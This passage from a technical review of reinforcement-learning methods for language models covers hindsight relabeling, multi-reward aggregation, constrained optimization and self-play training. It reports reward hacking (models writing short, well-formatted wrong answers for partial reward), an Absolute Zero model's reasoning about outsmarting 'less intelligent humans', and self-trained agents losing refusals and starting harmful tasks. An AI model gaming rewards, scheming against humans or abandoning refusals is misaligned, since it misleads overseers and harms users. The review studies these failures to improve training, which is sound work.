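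They also adapted the method from *The Wisdom of Hindsight* to robots. After 20 steps, it reached only 1.5%, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for their own method. The adapted version imitates every relabeled attempt, while their own method compares attempts by reward and keeps the original objective, so relabeling alone doesn't guarantee a gain.

### What a check on the new instruction can miss

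A response can pass a check against its new instruction even if that instruction omits constraints from the original. In *AgentHER*, one model writes the new request and a second model, from a different developer, checks it against the record of the agent's actions. Human reviewers judged 5.9% of the relabeled attempts invalid when a single model did both jobs, and 2.9% when the second model did the checking.

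Neither the second model nor the human reviewers saw the original request, though. In one case, a user asked for a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that had vegan menus and was open on Sundays after 9 p.m. The agent found no starred restaurant, and the relabeled request asked for the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu. The judges accepted it because they considered the missing constraints "satisfied vacuously", a standard that any deleted constraint would meet.

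Ding discards attempts with major errors, such as invented observations or catastrophic misuse of a tool, but treats constraint violations as minor. These violations made up 30.7% of the failures on web tasks. Treating them as minor makes sense when the constraint is about a restaurant's opening hours. But if the constraint was "don't email the customer list to anyone", the same rule could turn a serious breach into a good example of sending email.

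Two judges can also miss factual errors. Another user wanted a list of a software project's open issues that had not been updated for 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, filtered out the eight with recent updates, and reported that none were stale, although three remained. The judges accepted the attempt as a success at listing all the open issues, even though the agent's summary mentioned only eight.

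Although relabeling removed constraints from individual requests, it widened the range of tasks in the training data. The agent's real successes covered 11 of 18 types of task, while the relabeled attempts covered 14, including three rare types that the successes lacked.

The robot experiments have a similar gap. The scoring query checks whether the objects ended up in the right places. Neither it nor the other query covers whether the robot broke something on the way, so a robot that knocked over a glass while moving the bowl could still earn full reward.

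### When the deleted constraint concerns safety

None of the HiR experiments tested safety constraints or refusals. The benchmarks mostly cover format, length, style and content, and the results may not carry over to safety constraints, because deleting a safety constraint doesn't make a harmful response safe. A long response is acceptable once the word limit is deleted, but a leaflet that states a lethal dose is still dangerous after the constraint against stating one is deleted, and HiR would give it a reward of 1.

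The contrast between the two instructions could teach a model to avoid stating lethal doses when told to and to state them otherwise. The model would then score better on any benchmark that spells out its constraints, while becoming less safe for the many users who don't add a safety rule.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, offer indirect evidence that the wording of the training instruction matters here. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it misbehave in unrelated conversations too. Adding an instruction to the training data that described the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced this spread. A similarly worded instruction that left out the behaviour did not. Their explanation is that training puts less pressure on the model's general character to change if the instruction already accounts for the behaviour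 in the data.

HiR's shortened instruction resembles the instruction that left out the behaviour. The comparison is loose, because these models learned from a fixed dataset without HiR's contrasting pairs. Naming the behaviour also only partly worked, since the models still wrote insecure code without the added instruction, and some other instructions could still bring out the wider misbehaviour. Even so, the resemblance is a reason to test a model trained with HiR on requests that do not state the safety rule.

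Another method reverses a failed constraint instead of deleting it. Suppose one response meets constraints A, B, C and D, and another meets D, E and F. If preference training favors the first because it meets more constraints, the model may also learn that E and F are undesirable. In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this by rewriting E and F as their opposites, so that the preferred response meets every constraint. For example, "fewer than 200 words" becomes "at least 200 words". With Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average score on one benchmark of long conversations from 62.5% with ordinary preference training to 67.1%, and on another from 66.7% to 69.2%.

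Reversing a failed constraint, unlike deleting it, keeps its subject in the instruction, but it has an obvious drawback for safety. The opposite of "don't state a lethal dose" is a request for one, so training would reward the model for supplying it and risk teaching it to provide dangerous information on request. Deletion risks teaching the model to volunteer such information.

A simpler precaution would be to mark safety constraints as undeletable and replay only the responses that meet them. In the leaflet example, this would leave 1.7% of responses to replay. Only about one in ten groups of six responses would contain a usable one, and the model would need about 116 attempts on average to produce two. The precaution would protect the constraint but give up most of HiR's benefit on the instructions where the model breaks that constraint most often.

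A rule against replaying responses that break a safety constraint would exclude far fewer responses if the model usually meets that constraint. If the model met the ban on lethal doses 99% of the time and each of the four layout rules 90% of the time, the rule would exclude only about 3% of failed responses. Without it, HiR would reward some of these violations.

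## Several rewards at once: when the easier one wins

When developers add up the scores for several requirements, as in the leaflet example, a model tends to improve first on whichever requirement it can learn fastest. That may not be the one it met most often at the start, so initial pass rates alone don't predict which requirement the model will neglect.

### What a total hides

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) shows that adding up the scores also loses information. Suppose there are two requirements, each worth 1, and GRPO samples two answers per prompt. If one answer meets neither requirement and the other meets one, the totals are 0 and 1. GRPO subtracts their average, 0.5, and divides by their standard deviation, 0.7071, which gives −0.7071 and +0.7071. If the better answer meets both requirements instead, the totals are 0 and 2, the average is 1 and the standard deviation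 is 1.4142. This again gives −0.7071 and +0.7071, so meeting both requirements earns no more credit than meeting one.

GDPO normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results. In the first case only one reward varies, and the answers get ±0.7071. In the second case both vary, and the answers get ±1.4142. GDPO then rescales the scores across the whole batch of prompts, which preserves the two-to-one ratio.

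Separate normalization also gives more credit for a rare success. Suppose that in a group of eight answers, one meets only a hard requirement, four meet only an easy one and three meet neither. Each of the first five earns a total reward of 1, so GRPO gives them all the same advantage. GDPO gives an advantage of 1.54 to the answer that met the hard requirement and 0.58 to each of the four that met the easy one. However, *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by a small spread raises the minimum noise in the update in inverse proportion to the reward's variance. All else being equal, that minimum is about 25 times higher for a requirement with a pass rate of 0.01 than for one with a pass rate of 0.5.

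GDPO doesn't give every combination of rewards a different score. If two answers in a group of three meet one requirement and the third meets the other, the two normalized rewards are exact opposites. With equal weights they cancel out, so all three answers score zero, as they do in GRPO. Liu and colleagues describe this case but say GDPO would give the answers nonzero scores.

In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.81% accuracy and 80.66% correct format, compared with 30.18% and 76.33% for GRPO. When they ran GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, accuracy was 29.26%, but correct format fell from 4.74% before training to 0%, probably because the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1.

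### Why extra weight is often not enough

Liu and colleagues next trained models on 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or word fragments). With either method, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B earned nearly the maximum reward for length within about the first 100 of 500 training steps, while its correctness fell.

They varied the weight of the length reward on a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, and kept the correctness weight at 1. The table shows percentages on AIME, a difficult competition. Before training, 55.4% of the model's answers were correct and 85.6% were too long.

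| Answers that earn the length reward | Weight | GRPO: correct | GRPO: too long | GDPO: correct | GDPO: too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All short ones | 1 | 50.2 | 2.1 | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| | 0.5 | 52.1 | 2.3 | 53.8 | 0.8 |
| | 0.25 | 53.3 | 4.9 | 54.7 | 3.9 |
| Only short and correct ones | 1 | 53.3 | 29.2 | 57.7 | 12.3 |
| | 0.25 | 56.8 | 51.2 | 57.7 | 32.8 |

Length was the harder requirement by pass rate, since the model met it only 14.4% of the time. But it was much easier to learn, because a model can shorten any answer, even to a problem it can't solve.

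Halving the length weight barely changed how many answers were too long. Even when correctness counted four times as much as length, accuracy stayed below its starting level. GRPO's accuracy did rise as the length weight fell, but these differences are small for a test of 30 problems, where one problem is worth about three points.

The same thing happened with a safety requirement in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, where Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to plan a car's path. They added up four equally weighted rewards, for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the correct direction, and a mix of progress and comfort. The progress score rose from 0.836 to 0.968, while the share of scenes in which the car stayed on the drivable area fell from 78.9% to 62.5%. Even when they put 80% of the weight on staying there, the share remained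 below its starting point, at 64.3% with summed rewards and 76.5% with separate normalization.

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with equal rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn two points out of three. As these became more common, fewer groups contained a correct answer to learn from.

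Training lowered the model's average accuracy on three benchmarks from 55.9% to 37.5%. Doubling the weight of accuracy relative to each of the other rewards gave 45.9%, and GDPO with equal weights gave 52.5%. Yuan and colleagues' method recalculates the weights during training, raising the weight of a reward that is low compared with the others, fluctuates a lot or has stopped improving. It reached 60.7%, although the model followed the format only 70% of the time, compared with 94% under fixed equal weights. Fixed equal weights don't always lower accuracy, since a weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, improved from 8.5% to 15.9% with them.

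### Later tests of GDPO

GDPO also works with graded rewards. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) of Apple trained models to describe images, with rewards for correct statements, coverage and good writing. They found that normalizing each reward separately worked better than applying GRPO to the summed rewards. Their version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved on all three established benchmarks they used. A competing model trained mainly to write useful captions scored higher on the usefulness benchmark (82.6 against 75.0), but its score in side-by-side comparisons of captions fell from −34.0 to −50.6, while the BalCapRL model's rose to −3.8.

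Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* that separate normalization is still a form of weighting, because conflicting rewards compete within the same update. They instead learn a separate behaviour for each reward, plus one for failures of any kind, and combine the predictions as the model writes. In their tool-use tests, GDPO's correctness fell as they added rewards for format and length.

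Liu and colleagues' own programming results show a similar pattern. When they added a third reward, for code that runs without errors, GDPO's pass rate fell on all four test sets. On the set with the largest drop, the pass rate fell from 48.4% to 45.1%, while the share of programs with errors fell from 36.2% to 28.0%.

Liang and colleagues also tested helpfulness and harmlessness, which are closer to the safety question. On one set of prompts, GDPO scored 2.95 for helpfulness and 3.44 for harmlessness, slightly below summed GRPO's 3.03 and 3.49. Their own method scored 3.17 and 3.65. But their formula for GDPO does the final rescaling within each group instead of across the batch. In the two-answer example, this would turn ±1.4142 back into ±0.7071, so their comparison may understate GDPO's performance.

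### Paying the easy reward only for correct answers

Instead of changing the reward weights, developers can give the easy reward only to answers that also meet the hard requirement. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiment, a short wrong answer then gets 0, a long correct one gets 1, and a short correct one gets 2.

With GDPO and equal weights, the gate raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, slightly above the model's starting level, but it also raised the share of answers that were too long from 0.2% to 12.3%. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 68.8% to 70.4%. With GRPO and equal weights, the gate improved the AIME score, but the average stayed at 68.3%.

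Liu and colleagues report that the weights work more predictably once the gate is in place. This is only partly true of GDPO on AIME. Reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 raised the share of overlong answers from 12.3% to 31.9%, but further cuts changed it by less than one percentage point.

*What Broke & Why* also recommends gating secondary rewards behind correctness. Its evidence is four failed runs with variants of GDPO, none of which beat a single gated reward. One run crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so the four runs suggest that the method can be hard to use, but they are not a controlled comparison.

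### A penalty that grows while the limit is broken

The other main approach, constrained optimization, sets a limit on how often the model may break a requirement and lets training find the weight. Write $J_R$ for the expected reward, $J_C$ for the expected cost (such as the rate of harmful answers) and d for the limit on that cost. The Lagrangian, the function that combines them, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi)-d\bigr)$$

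Training changes the model π to raise this quantity. It also adjusts the multiplier λ, which sets the size of the penalty and can't fall below zero:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\bigr)$$

Here η sets the speed of adjustment. The multiplier grows while the model exceeds the limit and shrinks once the model is within it.

Dai and colleagues brought this idea to language models in 2023 with Safe RLHF, a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback. As *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes, they built two datasets from the same questions and answers, one comparing the answers' helpfulness and the other their harmlessness. They could then score harm separately and set a limit on it. One weakness is that the model and the multiplier can keep changing in response to each other. *Provable Last-Iterate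 Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out that the simple version may settle only on average over training, whereas developers release the final model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a model may break the limit while the multiplier is still adjusting.

In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) used a small model that answers questions about images, and set limits of 10% on harmful help and 10% on refusals of harmless requests, with η = 0.5. Suppose the multiplier λ for harm is 1 and the measured harm rate is 30%. The next λ is 1 + 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 1.10. Suppose also that two answers to a harmful request have harm scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Each answer's basic reward is 1 minus its harm score, and the penalty subtracts λ times that score. With λ = 1, the penalized rewards are −0.8 and 0.8, a gap of 1.6. With λ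 = 1.10, they are −0.89 and 0.79, a gap of 1.68.

Ordinary GRPO cancels this increase because it divides by the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the gap. The two answers therefore get ±0.7071 at any value of λ. In Han's experiment, the multiplier for harm rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without reducing harm. The model gave harmful answers to 10.2% of test prompts, compared with 8.9% after training with no limits. Normalizing the basic reward and the penalty separately, as Girgis and colleagues had proposed, lets the multiplier take effect.

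A biased scorer caused another problem by estimating the refusal rate on harmless training prompts at 18% when the true rate was 2%. The multiplier for refusals therefore kept rising and pushed the model away from refusing. Han corrected the scores with a few hundred labelled answers. The table gives percentages on 1,037 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones that look risky.

| Version | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless requests |
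|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1 | 3.0 |
| Before training, with an instruction to decline harmful requests | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Ordinary GRPO without limits | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| Limits with the biased scorer | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| Limits with the corrected scorer | 4.8 | 4.0 |

The last three rows are averages over three runs, and harm was lower with the corrected limits than with ordinary GRPO in every run. Refusals of harmless requests rose by a few percentage points, much less than with the written instruction. On HADES, a set of harder attacks that hide the intent in images and were not used in training, harmful answers fell from 28.9% under ordinary GRPO to 12.8% with the corrected limits. This is good evidence that a multiplier can help a model meet a safety requirement even on disguised requests.

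Girgis and colleagues used the same approach to protect correctness on GSM8K, making short answers the main reward and limiting how often the model could be wrong or break the format. Qwen2.5-7B answered 88.7% of problems correctly in an average of 257 tokens. With GDPO, it cut its answers to 127 tokens but got only 76.8% right.

### When every answer fails

Gates and multipliers work only when some answers meet the hard requirement. Suppose a model gives four equally harmful answers to a harmful request, with usefulness scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If developers reward usefulness only in harmless answers, all four earn 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

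With a multiplier, each answer instead loses the same amount, λ. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which cancels the penalty and leaves only the differences in usefulness. However large λ becomes, the update makes the most useful harmful answer more likely. The gate is therefore safer when every answer in the group is harmful, because it produces no update instead of reinforcing one of them. Meanwhile, the failures keep raising λ, which strengthens the penalty on prompts where only some answers are harmful. Yuan and colleagues' changing weights have the same limitation, because increasing the weight on a reward that is zero for every answer has no effect.

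*LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains models that write several tokens at once, with rewards for accuracy and speed. When every answer in a group was wrong, the speed reward dominated, and the model learned to be fast without being correct. The method therefore discards any prompt for which none of the 32 sampled answers is correct. This stops the model from exploiting the speed reward, but it also discards a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 about 72% of the time.

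Han's training set lost prompts in a similar way. Han kept only 130 of 598 candidate harmful prompts, those for which four sampled answers included both harmful and harmless ones. If a model gives harmful answers to a prompt 90% of the time, all four will be harmful about two-thirds of the time, and the rule will exclude that prompt along with those the model already handles well. Han's scorer gives a probability of harm, not a yes or no, so four harmful answers could still get slightly different scores and provide some signal. Adding a safety instruction to the prompt, or using a few human-written refusals, could also supply the missing harmless answers.

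A gate can lower performance even when attempts often pass it. In one of Girgis and colleagues' driving experiments, any serious violation reduced the whole reward to zero. The overall driving score fell from 0.651 to 0.612, whereas separate limits with multipliers raised it to 0.774. Girgis and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of signal whenever the car breaks a rule. That may not be the full explanation, since the car already stayed on the drivable area in 79% of scenes. When every attempt in a group obeys the rules, the attempts differ only in progress and comfort, and GRPO scales those differences up to full strength. This could reward increasingly risky driving until the car starts to break the rules. Consistent with this, the share of scenes without a collision fell from 95.3% to 89.7%.

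Multipliers can still miss rare failures, because the limit applies to an average. Suppose one harmful request in 20 uses a disguise that always gets past the model, and the model handles the rest perfectly. The harm rate is 5%, which is within Han's 10% limit, so the multiplier shrinks to zero and removes the penalty. A separate limit for disguised requests would keep the penalty in place, but developers would first have to know about the disguise and collect examples of it.

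## Models that write their own tasks: Absolute Zero, SEAgent and the loss of refusals

Gates and multipliers only work if some training prompt tests the requirement. When a model writes its own tasks, developers no longer choose the prompts, and a requirement can drop out of training because no task involves it. In the systems tested so far, models trained this way got better at programming, mathematics or using a computer, but worse at refusing harmful requests. Some had refused almost all such requests before training, so the difficulty of refusing can't explain the loss, but it is unclear whether the self-written tasks caused it.

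### How Absolute Zero picks a task

All of Absolute Zero's tasks involve short Python programs. In a deduction task, the solver gets a program and an input and predicts the output. In an abduction task, it gets the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce that output. In an induction task, it gets a short description and half of a set of input-output pairs, and writes a program that must also work on the other half. Zhao and colleagues started the process with a single program that returns its input unchanged. After that, each prompt to the proposer included a few of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different.

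A new program has to run without errors and give the same output twice. The only safety check in the process is that the program must also avoid certain software packages that could damage the system it runs on.

The solver then attempts the task n times. If a share s of the attempts succeed, the proposer earns 1 − s, except that it earns nothing if every attempt fails. (If every attempt succeeds, 1 − s is zero anyway.) For a task with pass rate p, the average of 1 − s is 1 − p. That average includes a payment of 1 whenever all n attempts fail, which happens with probability $(1-p)^n$, and the exception cancels this payment. The proposer's expected reward is therefore

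$$(1-p)-(1-p)^n$$

The table shows this for 8 and 64 attempts. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses 8 in a similar system.

| Pass rate | Expected reward, 8 attempts | Expected reward, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With eight attempts per task, the reward is highest on average for fairly hard tasks, with a pass rate of about 0.26. A task with a pass rate of 0.01 earns about as much as one with a pass rate of 0.93. The rule gives its maximum reward, 0.875, to a task solved exactly once in eight attempts, but a task with a pass rate of 0.01 is rarely solved even once. With 64 attempts, the peak moves to a pass rate of about 0.06, so developers can get the proposer to write harder tasks by running more attempts.

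The reward makes the hardest tasks less common but doesn't remove them. The solver trains on a pool of all valid tasks, including those that earned the proposer no reward. Zhao and colleagues also compare each answer with the average for its type of task, whereas GRPO compares it with other attempts at the same task. A task that the solver always fails can therefore still produce an update, but the update only makes the wrong answers less likely. On average, every task gets the same weight on ∇p, the gradient of the solver's success rate, as under REINFORCE, so a rare success on a hard task gets no extra weight.

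The learnability reward may not matter much in practice. With the full method, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.8% on tests of programming and mathematics. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the average was 45.4%. Hiding the earlier tasks from the proposer lowered the average more, to 43.8%.

The method also improved results on hard tests. The version of Qwen2.5-7B specialised in programming rose from 21.9% to 38.2% on OlympiadBench, and from two to six correct answers out of 30 on the 2024 AIME, although it had trained on no mathematics problems. Ten models that other researchers had trained on human-selected problems all had lower overall averages. These results are good evidence that skill carries over from self-made tasks, but they don't establish whether a curriculum with more of the hardest tasks would have done better.

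### Problems with no successes

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test on problems a model almost never solves. They picked out 22 competition problems that Qwen3-8B had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts, then trained the model in several ways on the same stream of problems, with the same number of examples. Training on answers from a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, improved performance on 8 to 11 of the 22, while three kinds of training on the model's own answers improved it on at most two. The evidence was inconclusive for the ten problems the model had never solved.

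In that study, people had supplied the problems. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* approaches the same difficulty by letting the model write easier problems that lead up to the hard ones. Its method, SOAR, uses two copies of a model, a teacher and a student, and a set of mathematics problems that the model failed in all 128 attempts. The model might still be able to solve such a problem occasionally, because, as Xu and colleagues point out, 128 failures show only with 95% confidence that the pass rate is below about 2.3%. The teacher writes problems, the student trains on them, and the teacher earns a reward only if the student then does better on a sample of the hard set.

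Under this reward, an easy problem can earn the teacher a lot if the student learns something useful from it, while a problem at Absolute Zero's ideal pass rate can earn nothing. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (2026) reports that students learned with this method where ordinary reinforcement learning stalls. The method also outperformed learnability rewards and reliably avoided the instability and loss of variety typical of them. Whether the teacher's problems were well posed mattered more than whether its solutions were correct.

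SOAR's drawback is that it needs a lot of computing, because it has to train a student each time it measures progress. *CompassPlay* (2026) rebuilt SOAR with a few changes and needed 16 short training runs and 17 evaluations for every update of the teacher. Twenty updates took 109 hours of graphics processor time. Unlike Absolute Zero, SOAR also needs an outside list of hard problems. Developers could in principle put safety requirements on that list, but the experiments covered only mathematics.

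Another way to favour hard tasks, which takes less compute, is to change what the solver learns from. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) trains the solver only on problems it gets right at most half the time.

### The filter that keeps self-play stable

Self-play often fails completely, and many researchers have tried to prevent this with better rewards. Pu and colleagues found that the filter on tasks matters more. Their filter, which is close to Absolute Zero's, admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. They compared results with and without the filter under two rewards for the solver, one for matching the true output and one for agreeing with the solver's other answers to the same task. They used Python programs and programs in a small invented language in which every program has exactly one possible output. The table gives the percentage of test tasks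 the solver got right, with a range where they tried more than one reward for the proposer.

| Solver's reward | Filter | Python | Invented language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 14 | 53 |
| Correctness | On | 71 | 61 |
| Agreement | On | 67 | 60–63 |
| Correctness | Off | 0.2–0.6 | 50–58 |
| Agreement | Off | 0.2–0.7 | 18–38 |

Even the solver that never saw a true answer improved with the filter on, but every Python run collapsed without it. When the solver was rewarded for agreeing with itself, it learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned the full reward. When it was rewarded for being correct, the pool filled with programs whose output changes from run to run, so there was little to learn from. This second kind of collapse didn't occur in the invented language, which has no such programs.

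Letting through even a small share of bad programs did damage before it was visible in the test scores. When the filter let through 5% of the bad programs, the gap between how often the solver agreed with itself and how often it was right grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on new tasks of the same kind collapsed only when the filter let through 40%.

This may apply less to Absolute Zero, because its proposer is rewarded differently. The proposer's reward, as Pu and colleagues print it, is 1 − s, which gives full reward for a task that the solver never gets right. Absolute Zero gives no reward for such a task, so it might hold up somewhat better without a filter. The results do fit SOAR's finding that well-posed problems matter more than correct solutions.

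As a side effect, the filter excludes tasks that matter for safety. A request for help with a crime has no program to run and no output to compare, so it can't pass, and neither can a question with no answer.

### Fewer refusals after self-training

Zhao and colleagues found that a Llama model trained with their method wrote in its reasoning that it aimed to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this an "uh-oh moment", and it is a warning sign, but a single passage is only anecdotal evidence.

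Shao and colleagues tested the safety of four of the published Absolute Zero models and the models they started from. HarmBench has 400 harmful requests, HEx-PHI has 300 and SALAD-Bench has about 21,300. For these three benchmarks, the table shows the percentage of safe answers before and after self-training. For RedCode-Gen, which has 160 requests for malicious code, it shows the percentage of requests the model refused.

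| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 comparisons show a decline. Some of the smaller declines could be due to chance, but SALAD-Bench is so large that drops of six to nine points can't be sampling error.

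The meaning of the declines is less certain. These are base models, not finished assistants, and their safeguards were weak to begin with. A "safe" answer on the first three tests also doesn't have to be a refusal. On HEx-PHI, it is any answer that avoids the worst of five grades. A model that becomes better at following instructions may give fewer muddled, harmless answers, which lowers its score even if it is no more willing to help with a crime. This can't explain the declines on RedCode-Gen, which counts only clear refusals. The smaller programming model went from about 50 refusals to one, and the larger from 52 to eight.

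Shao and colleagues repeated the training on the two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every ten steps to see when the damage happens. Safety declined gradually throughout. They also tested Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct after training with AgentGen, a method in which a language model invents environments and planning tasks for an agent. Its safety also declined on a benchmark of 2,000 cases for agents.

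Refusal rates can fall further in assistants that start with strong safeguards. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) trained three small assistants for 500 steps each with either Absolute Zero or EVOL-RL, a method based on GRPO that uses self-generated mathematics problems. Under EVOL-RL, the share of 520 harmful requests refused fell from 99.0% to 69.9% for Qwen3-4B, from 98.7% to 75.4% for Gemma-2-2B and from 96.2% to 72.1% for Llama-3.2-1B. Absolute Zero had much the same effect. Most of the loss came in the first 200 steps, after which the rates levelled off, although Liu, Fu and Ho expect longer training to lower them further.

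A requirement that a model meets 96% to 99% of the time is easy, so even a proposer that could write harmful requests would at first earn only 0.01 to 0.04 for them under the learnability reward. Once refusals had fallen to 70%, the same requests would earn 0.3, and the proposer would have some reason to write them again. The reward for difficulty could therefore limit the loss of refusals if the tasks could include harmful requests, but in Absolute Zero they can't.

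A model can also lose refusals without any change to its parameters. Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent that refused 99.4% of malicious requests, but only 54.4% once it could consult notes on its own past work. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) finds that even harmless stored experience can reduce refusals.

### SEAgent

SEAgent learns to use a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. A separate curriculum generator gives it exploration tasks that get harder as it improves, and training concentrates on the steps that caused its recent failures. Shao and colleagues compared the trained agent with the model it started from, UI-TARS-7B-DPO, on 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a set of risky computer tasks.

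The share of cases in which the agent completed the unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The largest increase was on phishing websites, from 18.2% to 71.4%. In the multimedia cases, the share rose from 60.0% to 91.7%. In one of these, the user wanted to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers on social media. The original agent would refuse such instructions, but the trained one opened an image editor and began the task. The trained agent was safer in one category, reCAPTCHA tests, where unsafe completions fell from 44.4% to 12.5%. The 140 cases were spread over ten categories, so the figures for individual categories are imprecise.

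Part of the overall rise must come from skill. The trained agent succeeded at 31.8% of ordinary word-processor tasks, for example, compared with 4.4% before training, and an agent that can finish more tasks will finish more harmful ones. The benchmark therefore also uses GPT-4o to judge whether the agent *intended* the unsafe action, and by that measure too the agent became less safe in most categories. The phishing result is also hard to attribute to skill, because clicking on a bad link takes hardly any. The original agent avoided the unsafe action on those sites about four times in five, so this was another requirement that it usually met before training.

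### Are the self-made tasks to blame?

Shao and colleagues first checked whether Absolute Zero's self-play data contained anything harmful, and found only ordinary programming tasks and solutions. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to imitate the solutions to every task the model had solved during self-play. Only 52.25% of the fine-tuned copy's answers were safe, compared with 63.5% for the model after self-play and 70.5% before self-play.

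Plain imitation of the same material thus did more than twice as much damage as self-play. But the model wrote the tasks in both cases, so the experiment can't show whether human-written tasks would have been safer. Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning on harmless outside data can also weaken a model's safeguards.

A better comparison is with reinforcement learning on tasks that people wrote. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) took six models that had been trained with verifiable rewards on mathematics or programming and tested them on 1,418 harmful prompts from five sets. On average, the share of harmful answers was 3.2 percentage points lower than before training. In two models trained by supervised fine-tuning, it was 24.75 points higher. They conclude that training with verifiable rewards preserves safety.

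The average is misleading, though. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on the largest set, which has 1,000 prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rewards, mathematics | 26.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Rewards, mathematics | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Rewards, programming | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Rewards, mathematics | 9.9 | 15.7 |
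| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rewards, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rewards, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.9 | 50.3 |

The two models that improved started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had given harmful answers to most of the prompts. The other four models trained with rewards gave harmful answers slightly more often than before. Three of these increases are small enough to be chance. The increase for the 32-billion-parameter model is not, although that model showed no clear change on the four smaller sets. These results suggest that reinforcement learning on human-written tasks does far less harm than supervised fine-tuning, but may still do some.

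Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. Suppose that a model can answer a prompt x along several paths r, each with its own chance of success $g_x(r)$, and that training penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, with strength β. The best possible trained model then takes each path with probability

$$p^\star(r\mid x)=\frac{e^{g_x(r)/\beta}\;p_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

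where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's probability and Z(x) makes the total equal 1. If a path's chance of success has nothing to do with whether it is safe, the share of safe answers stays the same. A harmful request that earns no reward whatever the model does is a simple case, because the exponential is then 1 for every path and nothing moves.

This formula solves each prompt separately, but in a real network all prompts share the same parameters. An update on a mathematics problem can therefore also change the answer to a malware request that never appears in training. The argument leaves out this effect, which is how forgetting works. The independence condition is also fragile, because with β at 0.0001, the value for the smaller models, a path whose chance of success is only 0.001 higher than another's gains about 22,000 times as much weight.

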